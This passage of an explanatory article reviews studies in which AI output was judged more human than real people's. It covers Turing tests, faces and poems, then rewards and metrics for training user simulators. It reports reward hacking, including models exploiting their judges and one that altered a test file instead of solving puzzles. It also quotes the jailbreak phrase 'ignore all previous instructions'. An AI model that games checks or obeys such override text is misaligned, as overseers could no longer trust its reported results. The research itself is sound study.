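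Early scores were also a poor guide to how individual ideas would score later. The correlation was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for the excitement scores of AI ideas. The average scores of human ideas barely changed on three of the four measures, but this does not mean that reviewers could tell which of those ideas would succeed.

Differences in effort and dropouts could have distorted the comparison. People who carried out AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for human ideas, although they reported knowing the topic slightly better. Reviewers thought both groups had followed the original ideas equally closely and written equally good code, which suggests that unequal effort did not cause most of the gap. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. Only one left because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons.

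The later scores are also still expert opinions of a four-page paper, and they don't measure whether other researchers could reproduce or use the finding. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, so the results may not apply to research that needs large datasets or laboratory work. Developers have usually replaced a model by the time a careful follow-up is complete, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model tested here, is now several generations old.

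Si and colleagues suggest training a model to predict an idea's effectiveness from the results of past experiments. The model would give a faster answer and could also serve as a reward for training other models to produce ideas. Like any reward model, it could be overoptimised, so its developers would still need to carry out some of the highest-scoring ideas and correct its errors.

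## Machines judged more human than real people

A model can outscore people on diagnoses or research ideas because its work is better. That is much less likely to explain a high score on a Turing test, where the task is to imitate a person. Yet people have picked some machines as the human far more than half the time.

The Turing test comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. In its usual three-party form, an interrogator chats by text with two unseen witnesses, a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) presented the first solid evidence that a machine could pass this version.

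### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, normally four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators saw the two chats side by side and had five minutes to reach a verdict. The software delayed the machine's replies to imitate reading, thinking and typing.

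GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included details of the game and recent news. The persona prompt added a character, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with the basic prompt also played for comparison. The table shows how often interrogators picked each machine as the human, over 1,023 games.

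| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's low score is evidence that the interrogators weren't guessing at random, since that would have given every machine about 50%. GPT-4o might have scored much higher with a persona. In an earlier test, where people talked to one witness at a time, they judged GPT-4o with a persona prompt to be human 77% of the time.

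Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two main models after testing five prompts and seven models on a separate group of people. This was a form of best-of-n selection, with human verdicts as the score. The main experiment used new participants, so luck in that selection cannot have inflated the 73%. But the selection did favour whatever matched people's idea of a human.

The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added 15-minute games with another 205 people recruited through Prolific, bringing the total to nearly 500 participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only just statistically significant. LLaMa's win rate among Prolific participants was nine points lower than in the five-minute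 games. The extra time may have helped interrogators, but a drop of that size could also be chance.

### What interrogators asked and noticed

The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the interrogators' questions and reasons into categories. In 61% of the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included the tests of knowledge and reasoning that Turing imagined.

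Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate such answers because their training data contains so much writing about how it feels to be in love or to stand in the wind.

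When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). The most accurate verdicts relied instead on evidence such as how directly a witness dealt with questions, or whether the witness didn't know something that any AI should know. Many interrogators relied only on a feeling. One was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the person because it "had human vibes", while the real person had "human imitation vibes". Some thought ELIZA was the person because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic.

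People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at the task. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants with nearly every kind of question, perhaps because they shared a campus with the human witnesses.

### Reversing the verdicts

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means that interrogators mistook it for the human 73% of the time and were right only 27% of the time. Anyone who read their verdicts and always chose the other witness would have been right 73% of the time.

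This makes 73% a different kind of result from 50%, where the verdicts would contain no information about which witness is human. Reversing the verdicts at 73% would make them right 73% of the time, so they contain as much information as those of an interrogator who is right that often. Interrogators were responding to a real difference between GPT-4.5 and people, as the total variation bound in the first section implies, but they took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

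Someone could have known to reverse the judges' verdicts on GPT-4.5 without hindsight. The undergraduates played first, and GPT-4.5 won 69% of those games. Someone who noticed this and then reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 in the Prolific games would have been right 76% of the time. The same approach would not have worked for LLaMa. It won 56% of its games overall, but did slightly worse than the human witnesses with undergraduates and clearly better with Prolific participants.

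The common summary is that people could not tell the machine from a person. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, reports that people often could not tell the difference, and quotes Jones as saying it is relatively easy to make these models "indistinguishable from humans". *Who are you?* (2026) cites the 73% as evidence that models can be hard to distinguish from people.

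This summary is fair as a practical warning. Reversing verdicts only works for someone who knows which system they face, and the interrogators didn't. Against ELIZA, reversed verdicts would have been right 23% of the time. Interrogators were right in 53% of all 1,023 games, so reversing every verdict would have made them slightly less accurate. A model that people believe over a real person is also more useful to a fraudster than one they believe equally often.

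The summary is wrong as a description of GPT-4.5's behaviour, because a model that behaved just like the human witnesses would have scored about 50%. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, a criterion that doesn't separate models that match humans from models that outscore them. A machine that won every game would pass, even though reversing the interrogators' verdicts would identify it every time. The researchers also ran a second test, which showed that GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups.

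Turing's own standard would compare the machine with a human impersonator, whereas the human witnesses in the San Diego experiment only had to be themselves. *Who are you?* explains that Turing started from a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place.

### Can a machine be more human than people?

Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a score significantly above 50% might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They answer that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might usually win because of personality or manner. A machine could therefore seem more human than most people, just as it could write better code than most.

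They are right that a 73% win rate does not prove that a witness is a machine, since some people might score as high. The comparison with code is weaker, because code is judged on its quality, while a witness in this test is judged on how well it passes for a person. GPT-4.5 matched the interrogators' expectations better than the human witnesses did, and Jones and Bergen agree that the test measures this.

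They also doubt that surface tricks could explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than the real people it faced. But interrogators may judge the real people by the same surface features. The interrogators used many cues, but in principle relying on one is enough to let a machine beat real people, as with the preference for long answers in the first section's example. If interrogators went by slang alone, a machine that always used it would win 73% of games against people who used it 54% of the time.

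Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This would be worth testing, because if the human witnesses then did as well, the character would explain why GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than they were.

Other Turing tests show that interrogators don't always err in this direction. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time, compared with about 27% for GPT-4.5's interrogators. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 people compared real online discussions with simulated ones and picked the real one 61% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a near tie in a Finnish test, with 17 correct final verdicts, 16 incorrect ones and 3 undecided. With so few games, the interrogators' true accuracy when they reached a verdict could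 be from about 35% to 68%.

### Faces that looked more real than photographs

Psychologists had already found this reversal in judgments of faces, with no conversation involved. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, showed 124 White Americans photographs of White people mixed with White faces made by StyleGAN2, an image generator. Participants saw one face at a time and decided whether it was real. They judged 65.9% of the AI faces to be human, compared with 51.1% of the real faces.

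These figures imply that participants were right about 43% of the time, so reversing their answers would have raised their accuracy to about 57%. Miller and colleagues asked another 610 people to rate the faces on 14 attributes, such as symmetry, familiarity and smoothness of skin, without telling them that some were artificial. A statistical classifier using only the average ratings identified 94% of the faces correctly. People could evidently see the differences, but those trying to spot the AI faces did not know what the differences meant.

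The researchers traced most of the effect to the AI faces looking better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the photographs, all of which participants took as signs of a real person. Participants interpreted some other attributes correctly, including attractiveness, but these had less influence. Those who misjudged more of the AI faces also tended to be more confident. Miller and colleagues suggest that the generator exaggerates whatever is most typical in its training images, about 69% of which showed White people. In earlier data that they reanalysed, people judged AI faces to be human more often than photographs when the faces were White, but not when they were of other ethnic groups.

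The effect has not held up with every newer generator. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people on real faces and faces made with Adobe Firefly, which uses a different technique, diffusion. Participants classified 65.5% of the faces correctly. Converted to the scale used in the earlier experiment, their answers amount to judging about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the AI faces to be real.

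The type of generator may explain the change, since this time participants found the AI faces slightly more distinctive than the real ones. But participants had also studied labelled examples first, and the faces came from several ethnic groups, so the two experiments differ in at least three ways. Participants also showed no reversal with cloned voices, where they were right 54% of the time. A reversal is therefore a result about one generator and one group of judges at a particular time, and it may not hold for newer ones.

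### Poems that readers took for human work

The reversal was smaller for poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked non-experts to tell poems by ChatGPT from poems by well-known poets. Readers were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements, and were more likely to attribute the AI poems to a human author than the poets' own work. Machery is quoted calling such poems "more human than human" in Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025).

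The word "indistinguishable" in the paper's title has the same problem as the summaries of the Turing test, because readers who could not tell the two groups of poems apart would be right about half the time. The error is small here, since reversing every verdict would raise accuracy only to 53.4%. Such a small difference is easy to detect because there were so many judgements.

In a second experiment, readers rated ten poems on 14 qualities, including beauty and meaning. Smithsonian magazine reports that readers gave a poem higher ratings when they believed a person had written it, regardless of who actually had. Readers who were told nothing about authorship rated the AI poems higher on average. The researchers' best guess is that the AI poems were simpler and easier to follow, while readers thought the human poems were difficult because a machine had written them incoherently.

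The poems may not have been good, even though casual readers rated them highly. Davis (2024) disagreed with those readers in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, and the MFA writers described in the previous section judged prompted AI prose much more harshly than general readers did.

Other poetry tests have found differences in both directions, most of them small. In a 2017 test of a much simpler type of language model, readers attributed 53.8% of AI poems and 51.4% of human poems to people, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025). In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates attributed 52% of a model's poems and 54% of established poets' work to a human author, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) found a larger difference, with 54% of AI poems judged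 human against 42.5% of human ones, but it had only 16 judges and some of its figures are inconsistent.

### Less human but preferred

The poems that seemed more human were also better liked. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalysed ratings from readers who knew nothing about the authors and concluded that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. This link does not hold for every kind of writing.

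Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, paired AI answers with real users' answers to questions from the sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. A hundred university students saw each pair in random order, without labels. They chose which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would prefer to like or endorse. The AI answers came in three versions, and the table shows the share of pairs in which most students chose the AI answer.

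| AI version | Looked more human | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| Written with a real answer as an example | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| Over-explained passages rewritten | 31.1% | 67.4% |

The direct answers looked less human than the human reference in 93.3% of pairs but still won 60.4% of the preference votes. The published percentages correspond to 134 pairs, and the AI answer looked less human in 125 of them. Students preferred the AI answer in 74 of those 125, or 59%, so looking machine-written evidently did not stop an answer from winning.

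The other two versions looked human much more often, but gained only three to seven points in preference. The margins of error on the preference scores overlap, so the experiment does not show that rewriting made the answers more popular. Zhang and colleagues treat the preference result as supporting evidence only.

It is also unclear how closely the students' preferences would match real votes. In the data from the three sites, users' votes correlated mainly with emotional appeal and memorable wording, and had a weak negative correlation with explicit reasoning. AI answers written to be popular tended to contain more explicit reasoning. The students compared two answers side by side, so they may have rewarded completeness in an answer they would have scrolled past on a website.

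Zhang and colleagues warn that putting both questions on the same page may have influenced the results. Asking which answer looked human could have primed students to think about authorship before they gave a preference. This might have made them favour the human-looking answer, or choose the other one to show that they were treating the questions separately, as instructed. Asking separate groups the two questions would remove the problem and show whether people who are not thinking about authorship still prefer the answer that looks less human.

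## Training rewards that stop at the human level

People can prefer an answer that doesn't seem human to them, so developers who want a model to write like people have to reward similarity to human writing instead of preference. This matters most for user simulators, which play the user in a conversation so that developers can test or train an assistant without recruiting people. These simulators are useful only if they behave like real users.

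Rewarding a simulator for looking as human as possible can make it less realistic. Suppose real users abruptly change the subject in 30% of their messages, and judges mistake these changes for machine errors. A simulator that always stays on topic would then look more human to them than the users it imitates. Developers who tested an assistant with this simulator would never see how the assistant handles a change of subject.

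### How Turing-RL scores a reply

Wang and colleagues tried to limit this problem in Turing-RL, their method for simulating particular users of chatbots and Reddit. It has five steps:

1. Set aside some of a user's past conversations, and have a small GPT model summarise the person's habits, such as wording and usual length.
2. Fine-tune the open model Qwen3-8B on real users' replies, each paired with machine-written reasoning that could have led to it.
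3. Give the simulator a conversation with the user's next reply removed, and have it write four candidates.
4. Show a much larger Qwen model the user's history, the real reply and one candidate, with the two replies in random order, and ask which one the person wrote.
5. Turn the judge's answers into rewards, and adjust the simulator to make the better-scoring candidates more likely.

The judge rates which of two replies a human wrote on a scale from 1 (definitely the real reply) to 7 (definitely the simulated reply), with 4 as a tie. It first gives each reply up to one point each for responding to something in the conversation, having a purpose that suits the user, and matching the user's style, then subtracts penalties for faults such as chatbot phrasing. If the two totals differ by less than 0.25 points, the rating is 4. If the simulated reply leads by 0.25 to 1 point, the rating is 5.

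In one published training example, a user asked where rain comes from, and the assistant offered to say more about the water cycle. The user then wrote "is it safe to drink the rain", while the simulator wrote "What is the water cycle?" The judge gave the real message 2.8 points and the simulated one 2.0, for a score of 3. Its main reason was that this user consistently types in lower case and often leaves out question marks, but five of the user's seven earlier messages begin with a capital letter and six end with a question mark. The judge picked the right reply for a partly mistaken reason, and a simulator trained on many such verdicts could learn to type more carelessly than the real user.

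### What the cap leaves in place

If s is the judge's score, the reward is

(min{s, 5} − 1) / 6.

Wang and colleagues capped the reward at 0.67 to limit judge exploitation, which they saw in preliminary runs. A score of 3 earns 0.33, a 4 earns 0.50, and a 5, 6 or 7 earns 0.67.

The cap removes the incentive to go from 5 to 7, but a 5 still earns more than a tie. This difference can have a large effect on training because the algorithm compares the four candidates with each other and rescales the differences in their scores. If three candidates score 4 and one scores 5, the 5 gets the same boost as a 7 would without the cap. The cap matters most when several candidates already beat the real reply, because the algorithm then doesn't favor the one that beats it by more.

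Lowering the cap to 4 would not remove the incentive either. Suppose a third of a user's replies are typical of that person (+1), a third are average (0) and a third are untypical (−1), and the judge's score, s, is 4 plus the simulated reply's rating minus the real reply's. The table compares three simulators under four rewards. The last reward, 1 − |s − 4|/3, is highest at a tie (s = 4) and falls as the score moves away from 4 in either direction.

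| Reward | Same mix as the user | Always average | Always typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Cap at 5 (Turing-RL) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cap at 4 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Peak at 4 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

With either cap, the simulator that always writes typical replies scores highest, because typical replies protect against losses even when a win earns no more than a tie. The reward that peaks at 4 ranks this simulator last, but it ranks one that never varies above one that varies as the user does. A simulator cannot predict whether the real reply will be typical, so it gets closest on average by always aiming for the middle. A reward calculated from one pair at a time cannot enforce the right amount of variety.

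Turing-RL does use a two-sided reward for length. On chat, a reply loses nothing if its length in words or tokens is between 0.6 and 1.4 times that of the real reply. A reply twice as long as the real one loses about 0.09, roughly half the difference in reward between a score of 4 and a score of 5.

### What 57% may mean

The 57% win rate in the first section comes from a test in which 360 people each read the histories of ten users and tried to pick out the real replies. Wang and colleagues also tested a simulator with no training beyond fine-tuning and one trained to match the content of the real reply. The table shows how often people picked each simulator's replies as the real ones, and each figure is based on 600 judgements.

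| Simulator | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% ± 6 | 41% ± 5 |
| Content-matching reward | 50% ± 6 | 52% ± 5 |
| Turing-RL | 57% ± 5 | 50% ± 5 |

Wang and colleagues count the 57% as an improvement over the other two chat simulators, and the differences are statistically significant. But if the goal is for judges to be unable to tell the simulator from the user, the other two did better with these judges. On Reddit, Turing-RL clearly improved on fine-tuning, raising the score from 41% to 50%.

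The other chat simulators may have scored near 50% only because people missed their faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, rated Turing-RL's chat replies as far more human than those of the other simulators. To compare Sonnet with human judges, the team took the majority vote of about six people for each of 50 users per dataset. Sonnet identified the real reply more accurately than these majorities did in every condition except Turing-RL on chat, where their accuracy was similar.

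This comparison somewhat favours Sonnet because the team left out cases Sonnet scored as ties, while people had to choose every time. Low accuracy can also mean that a judge noticed a difference but misread it, as the interrogators did with GPT-4.5.

Several results suggest that Turing-RL slightly overshot the human level on chat. Sonnet's scores for it averaged 4.2 to 4.3, just above a tie, so the lead does not depend on one group of human judges. Sonnet also rated the simulator's chat replies as better grounded in the conversation and the user's history than the real replies. In one example the researchers chose, the real user changed direction while every simulator stayed with the previous point. Judges who know a user only from a few old conversations may find the more predictable reply more convincing.

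The reward may have caused this overshoot, since it was higher for a 5 than for a 4. Training the same simulator with different reward caps would test this, but the published comparisons vary the information about the user instead.

### Rewards for matching the real reply

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) found that rewarding a model for a judge's score of similarity to the real reply can lead training away from human behaviour, even though nothing can match that reply better than the reply itself. The study trained Qwen2.5-3B to write the next turn in everyday conversations. A second copy of that small model was the judge, and gave each attempt two scores from 0 to 1, one for having the same meaning as the real turn and one for including all its information.

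The combined score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the model reasoned before answering. Meanwhile, the average log-probability that the model gave to real turns fell, meaning it became worse at predicting what people had really said. Gandhi and colleagues also had two annotators compare 100 outputs from each model with the real turns and choose the more natural and appropriate one, with ties allowed.

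| Training | Log-probability of real turns | Win rate against real turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood of real turns | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood of real turns, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge-trained models wrote very long turns, repeated earlier ones word for word, asked needless questions and put alternative replies in brackets. Long or repetitive text can earn points for completeness even though nobody talks that way. Filters and a reward for length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. All the tricks worked less well with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, which the researchers had found too expensive to use in training. A reward that is highest for the human reply can therefore still fail if the judge scores very different text almost as high.

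Likelihood training does not need a judge because it raises the probability that the model gives to what people actually said. The average log-probability is highest when the model's probabilities match people's. If people use slang in 20% of replies, a model that expects slang 20% of the time has an average log-probability of −0.50 for whether slang appears, compared with −1.03 for a model that expects it 70% of the time. Using more slang than people do therefore lowers the score, however human the extra slang looks.

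The win rates of 47.25% and 49.75% are close to the ideal, but each is based on only 200 judgements, so the margin of error is about seven points. In addition, the annotators picked the more appropriate turn, which is a slightly different task from picking the one a person wrote.

Wang and colleagues tested both approaches and got different results. Their content-matching simulator roughly tied with real users, perhaps because it started from a fine-tuned model and lost points for unsupported content. With Sonnet as the judge, their version of likelihood training with reasoning did worse than both Turing-RL and content matching. They left out the original objective's fine-tuning term because training was more stable without it, so this was not a full test of the method.

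### Rewards for measurable features

Developers could also measure how human and machine writing differ, then reward a model for closing the gap. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried this with short Chinese essays by a very small model (0.6 billion parameters). The first reward measured how closely each essay, read aloud by a speech synthesiser, matched human essays in features such as pauses and pitch.

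Choosing essays by this reward brought their measured features closer to those of human essays, but readers didn't notice. In blind comparisons of 16 pairs, human raters chose the supposedly more human essay eight times and an LLM judge chose it nine times. In calibration tests, the same judge distinguished human essays from machine-written ones at least 92% of the time, so it was not simply insensitive to the difference.

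A second reward combined 18 measurable features of the writing, weighted to fit the LLM judge's earlier choices. On new prompts, the judge preferred the highest-scoring essay to the lowest-scoring one 62.5% of the time, with an interval from 39% to 84%. The judge's stated reasons included coherence and factual accuracy, which the features did not measure. A feature can help identify machine writing even if it isn't what makes the writing sound artificial to a reader.

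These negative results are weak because, by Qian's calculation, tests of this size can detect only preferences of about 85% or more. The rewards were also used only to select among finished essays, and training on the rewards might have had a larger effect.

Qian had more success training directly on the LLM judge's choices. The judge preferred the resulting essays to the starting model's about 83% of the time. But it had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the training pairs, and training on a larger set of its choices shrank the model's median essay to 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. Adding a likelihood term for the chosen essays restored part of the length.

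### Judges that learn alongside the model

A fixed judge keeps rewarding a feature even after the model overuses it. Developers can instead use a discriminator, a judge that they keep retraining on labelled examples of human text and the model's latest output. The repeated search for expert-aligned rubrics is similar, but it looks for new scoring instructions instead of training the judge.

Let P be the share of human outputs with some feature and Q the share of the model's outputs with it. If a discriminator sees equal numbers of both, the best estimate it can make of the probability that an output with this feature is human is

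D = P / (P + Q).

Suppose again that people use slang in 20% of replies and a simulator uses it in 70%. A reply with slang then has a 22% chance of being human, and one without it has a 73% chance. If D is the reward, the simulator gains by using less slang, even if people think slang sounds human. Once the simulator also uses slang in 20% of replies, D is 50% for both kinds of reply, so neither earns more reward.

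The simulator's average reward under the best discriminator is

Σ Q × P / (P + Q) = 1/2 − 1/4 × Σ (P − Q)² / (P + Q),

where the sums run over all kinds of output. The reward can never exceed 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only when the model's mix of outputs is the same as the human mix. In the slang example it is 0.37. Unlike a reward that peaks at a tie in each pair, this one penalises a simulator for always giving average replies, because the discriminator learns that average replies usually come from the simulator.

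The limit holds only while the discriminator is up to date. If it stopped learning in the slang example, the simulator could drop slang altogether and earn 0.73 per reply. The next discriminator would then treat slang as a sure sign of a human, and the simulator could go back to using it. This is one reason such training is often unstable.

*DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) updates the user simulator and the discriminator in separate rounds. Most of the team work at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, and they trained their simulator on 160,000 sessions with Ash's users. In each round, a new discriminator reads sessions from real users and the latest simulator, and estimates after every user message whether the session is real. The researchers find the two messages in each simulated session that did most to reveal that it was simulated, sample eight alternatives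 for each, and train the simulator to prefer the most convincing one.

These short rounds limit how long the simulator trains against any one discriminator, and Zhu and colleagues argue that the rounds naturally prevent it from exploiting its judge. But a simulator can still change too much within a round, and the team discarded many of the training pairs to avoid such overcorrection.

| Simulator | People's accuracy at picking the real session | Correlation with real failure rates |
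|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 67% | 0.53 |
| After round one | 64% | 0.69 |
| After round two | 56% | 0.82 |
| After round three | 55% | 0.78 |

To test whether the simulator is useful, Zhu and colleagues had it talk to 14 versions of the chatbot and compared how often each version made mistakes with simulated and with real users. The correlation (last column) rose substantially, though with only 14 chatbots the 95% intervals are wide, from about 0 to 0.83 before the first round and from 0.51 to 0.94 after the second. Off-the-shelf models playing the user were too compliant, so the chatbots made fewer mistakes with them than with real people.

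The human judges were on the team, so they weren't independent, but knowing the simulators' quirks probably made them harder to fool than strangers. With 100 pairs per simulator, their final score of 55% is compatible with guessing. The discriminator could still distinguish the third simulator's sessions from those of real users.

### Human style with better results

A discriminator can also keep a model's style human while another reward improves the quality of its work. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two rewards:

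reward = (1 if the output passes a check, otherwise 0) × D.

Only correct answers receive a reward, and the reward is larger if the answer looks like a person's. The model can therefore become correct more often than the people it learned from, but it gains nothing by seeming more human than they do.

For fixing faulty programs, the check was a set of tests. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the changes stayed about as small as those human programmers make. A model trained on the tests alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to.

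For short stories, the check was whether an LLM judge preferred the model's story to a human one. The model's win rate rose from 2% to 22%, as scored by a different judge, GPT-5.5. Training on the judge's preference alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones. About 30% were overwritten, a fault that was rare with the other methods. The discriminator helped prevent this because a tone that is much more common in the model's stories than in human ones is good evidence that the model wrote the story.

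The third task had a deliberately faulty check. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle but could also pass by altering the test file. Trained with the check alone, the model soon stopped solving the puzzles and altered the file instead. With a KL penalty added, more than 96% of outputs still cheated at every strength Damani and colleagues tried. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, then dropped, perhaps because the discriminator had learned to recognise it once it became common.

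The example solutions for this task came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them also cheated. A model that matched them exactly would have kept cheating 10% of the time. The trained model did better, since its final cheating rate was 1%, which also means it did not settle at the match the formula describes. If most of the examples had cheated, the discriminator would probably have encouraged cheating.

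Other researchers use discriminators for different tasks. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai and Provilkov (2025) train a reasoning model and a critic together on expert solutions, for problems whose answers can't be checked automatically. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2026) adds a discriminator when training an AI accompanist, because rewarding coherence alone tends to make the music less varied.

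Discriminators can rely on superficial features too. When Damani and colleagues let theirs read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short during training. They solved this by showing the discriminator only another model's description of each story's plot, style and tone. This made training more stable and raised the score from the story judge. But the discriminator can correct only the differences that appear in the description, so the model could still overuse a phrase without losing reward.

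## Evaluations in which a tie with humans is the best score

A reward that stops rising at the human level needs an evaluation score that also stops rising there. Win rate doesn't meet this need, since a model that wins 73% of comparisons always ranks above one that ties with humans at 50%. Some researchers who test user simulators therefore use two-sided scores, which get worse as a result moves away from a tie in either direction.

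### Turing distance

A judge sees two conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and picks the real one. If the judge is right p% of the time,

Turing distance = |p − 50|.

The best score is 0 and the worst is 50. In the three-party Turing test, interrogators had an accuracy of 27% with GPT-4.5, which is 23 points from 50%. An accuracy of 73% would give the same score.

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between paid workers and nine AI assistants, about half on mathematics problems and half on writing a document. GPT-4o then played the users under various prompts. It also acted as the judge, comparing each simulated conversation with the real one twice, once in each order. The distances ranged from 5 to 41 points.

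Message length explained much of the gap in document writing. One simulator averaged 124 words per message, while real users averaged 33. When Dou and colleagues told it roughly how long each user's messages were, its average fell to 31 words and its distance fell from 38 points to 11.

Turing distance doesn't show the direction of an error. Accuracies of 45% and 55% both give a distance of 5 points, but the simulator looks more human than the real user at 45% and less human at 55%. A developer would need to make opposite changes to fix these errors, so evaluators should publish the accuracy too.

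Even a perfect simulator would also score above zero by chance, with an average distance of about 4 points in a test of 100 comparisons and 2 points in a test of 400. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its simulator's distance on SimulatorArena was 3.6 points lower than that of Claude Opus 5, the best general model tested. A gap of that size would normally need about 1,500 independent comparisons per simulator to be statistically significant, so some of the lead may be luck.

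### Ranking the same results by win rate

In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) also ask a judge which of two users sounds more human. They subtract 0.5 from the simulator's win rate and describe a simulator that scores near 0 as indistinguishable from a real user. But their charts mark higher scores as better, and they call Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the most human-like simulators partly because both clearly beat the real users on some datasets.

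The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking. In one experiment, Hathidara and colleagues gave simulators either a full description of the user's goal and manner or just a short topic. The table shows results on ClariQ, a set of dialogues built around clarifying questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and also rated, from 0 to 1, how closely each simulated user resembled the real one.

| Simulator | Prompt | Win rate | Turing distance | Similarity to the real user |
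|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full description | 41.9% | 8.1 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4o | Topic only | 59.1% | 9.1 | 0.219 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Full description | 62.0% | 12.0 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Topic only | 83.8% | 33.8 | 0.189 |

Claude Sonnet 4, given only a topic, ranks first by win rate but last by both Turing distance and similarity to the real user. With so little information, the simulator wrote fluent, human-sounding messages but drifted from what the user had wanted. The first three similarity scores are close together and all come from one judge, so their exact order matters less than the result in the last row.

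The benchmark also includes two controls. The human–human control compares a real conversation with itself, and the proxy–proxy control does the same with a simulated one. Hathidara and colleagues use them to rescale the win rate:

calibrated score = (win rate − proxy–proxy score) / (human–human score − proxy–proxy score),

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the judge cannot tell the simulator from a human. But both controls should come out at 0.5, which makes the denominator zero. The formula then substitutes one millionth, so a win rate of 0.49 becomes 0 and a win rate of 0.51 becomes 1. A win rate of 0.84 also becomes 1, although the judge could clearly see a difference.

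### Careless judges

Comparing a text with itself cannot show whether a judge is paying attention. A judge who picks at random gives every simulator a perfect tie, so a test also needs pairs with a known difference that a careful judge would notice.

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates customers who chat with merchants' service agents on a mobile app. Human annotators picked out its conversations with 49.5% accuracy, close to chance, but were right more than 98% of the time when general models played the customer. The second figure makes the first much more informative. If annotators guess on a share r of pairs and are right on all the others, their accuracy is 1 − r/2, so accuracy above 98% means they guessed on less than 4% of the pairs with general models.

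An easy control shows only that judges notice obvious differences. General models tend to write long, polite messages when they play users, and an annotator who spots those messages could still miss a simulated customer who gives in too quickly. A harder test would add subtler changes, such as real conversations with one message replaced, and report the smallest change that judges reliably detect.

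### Errors that cancel out

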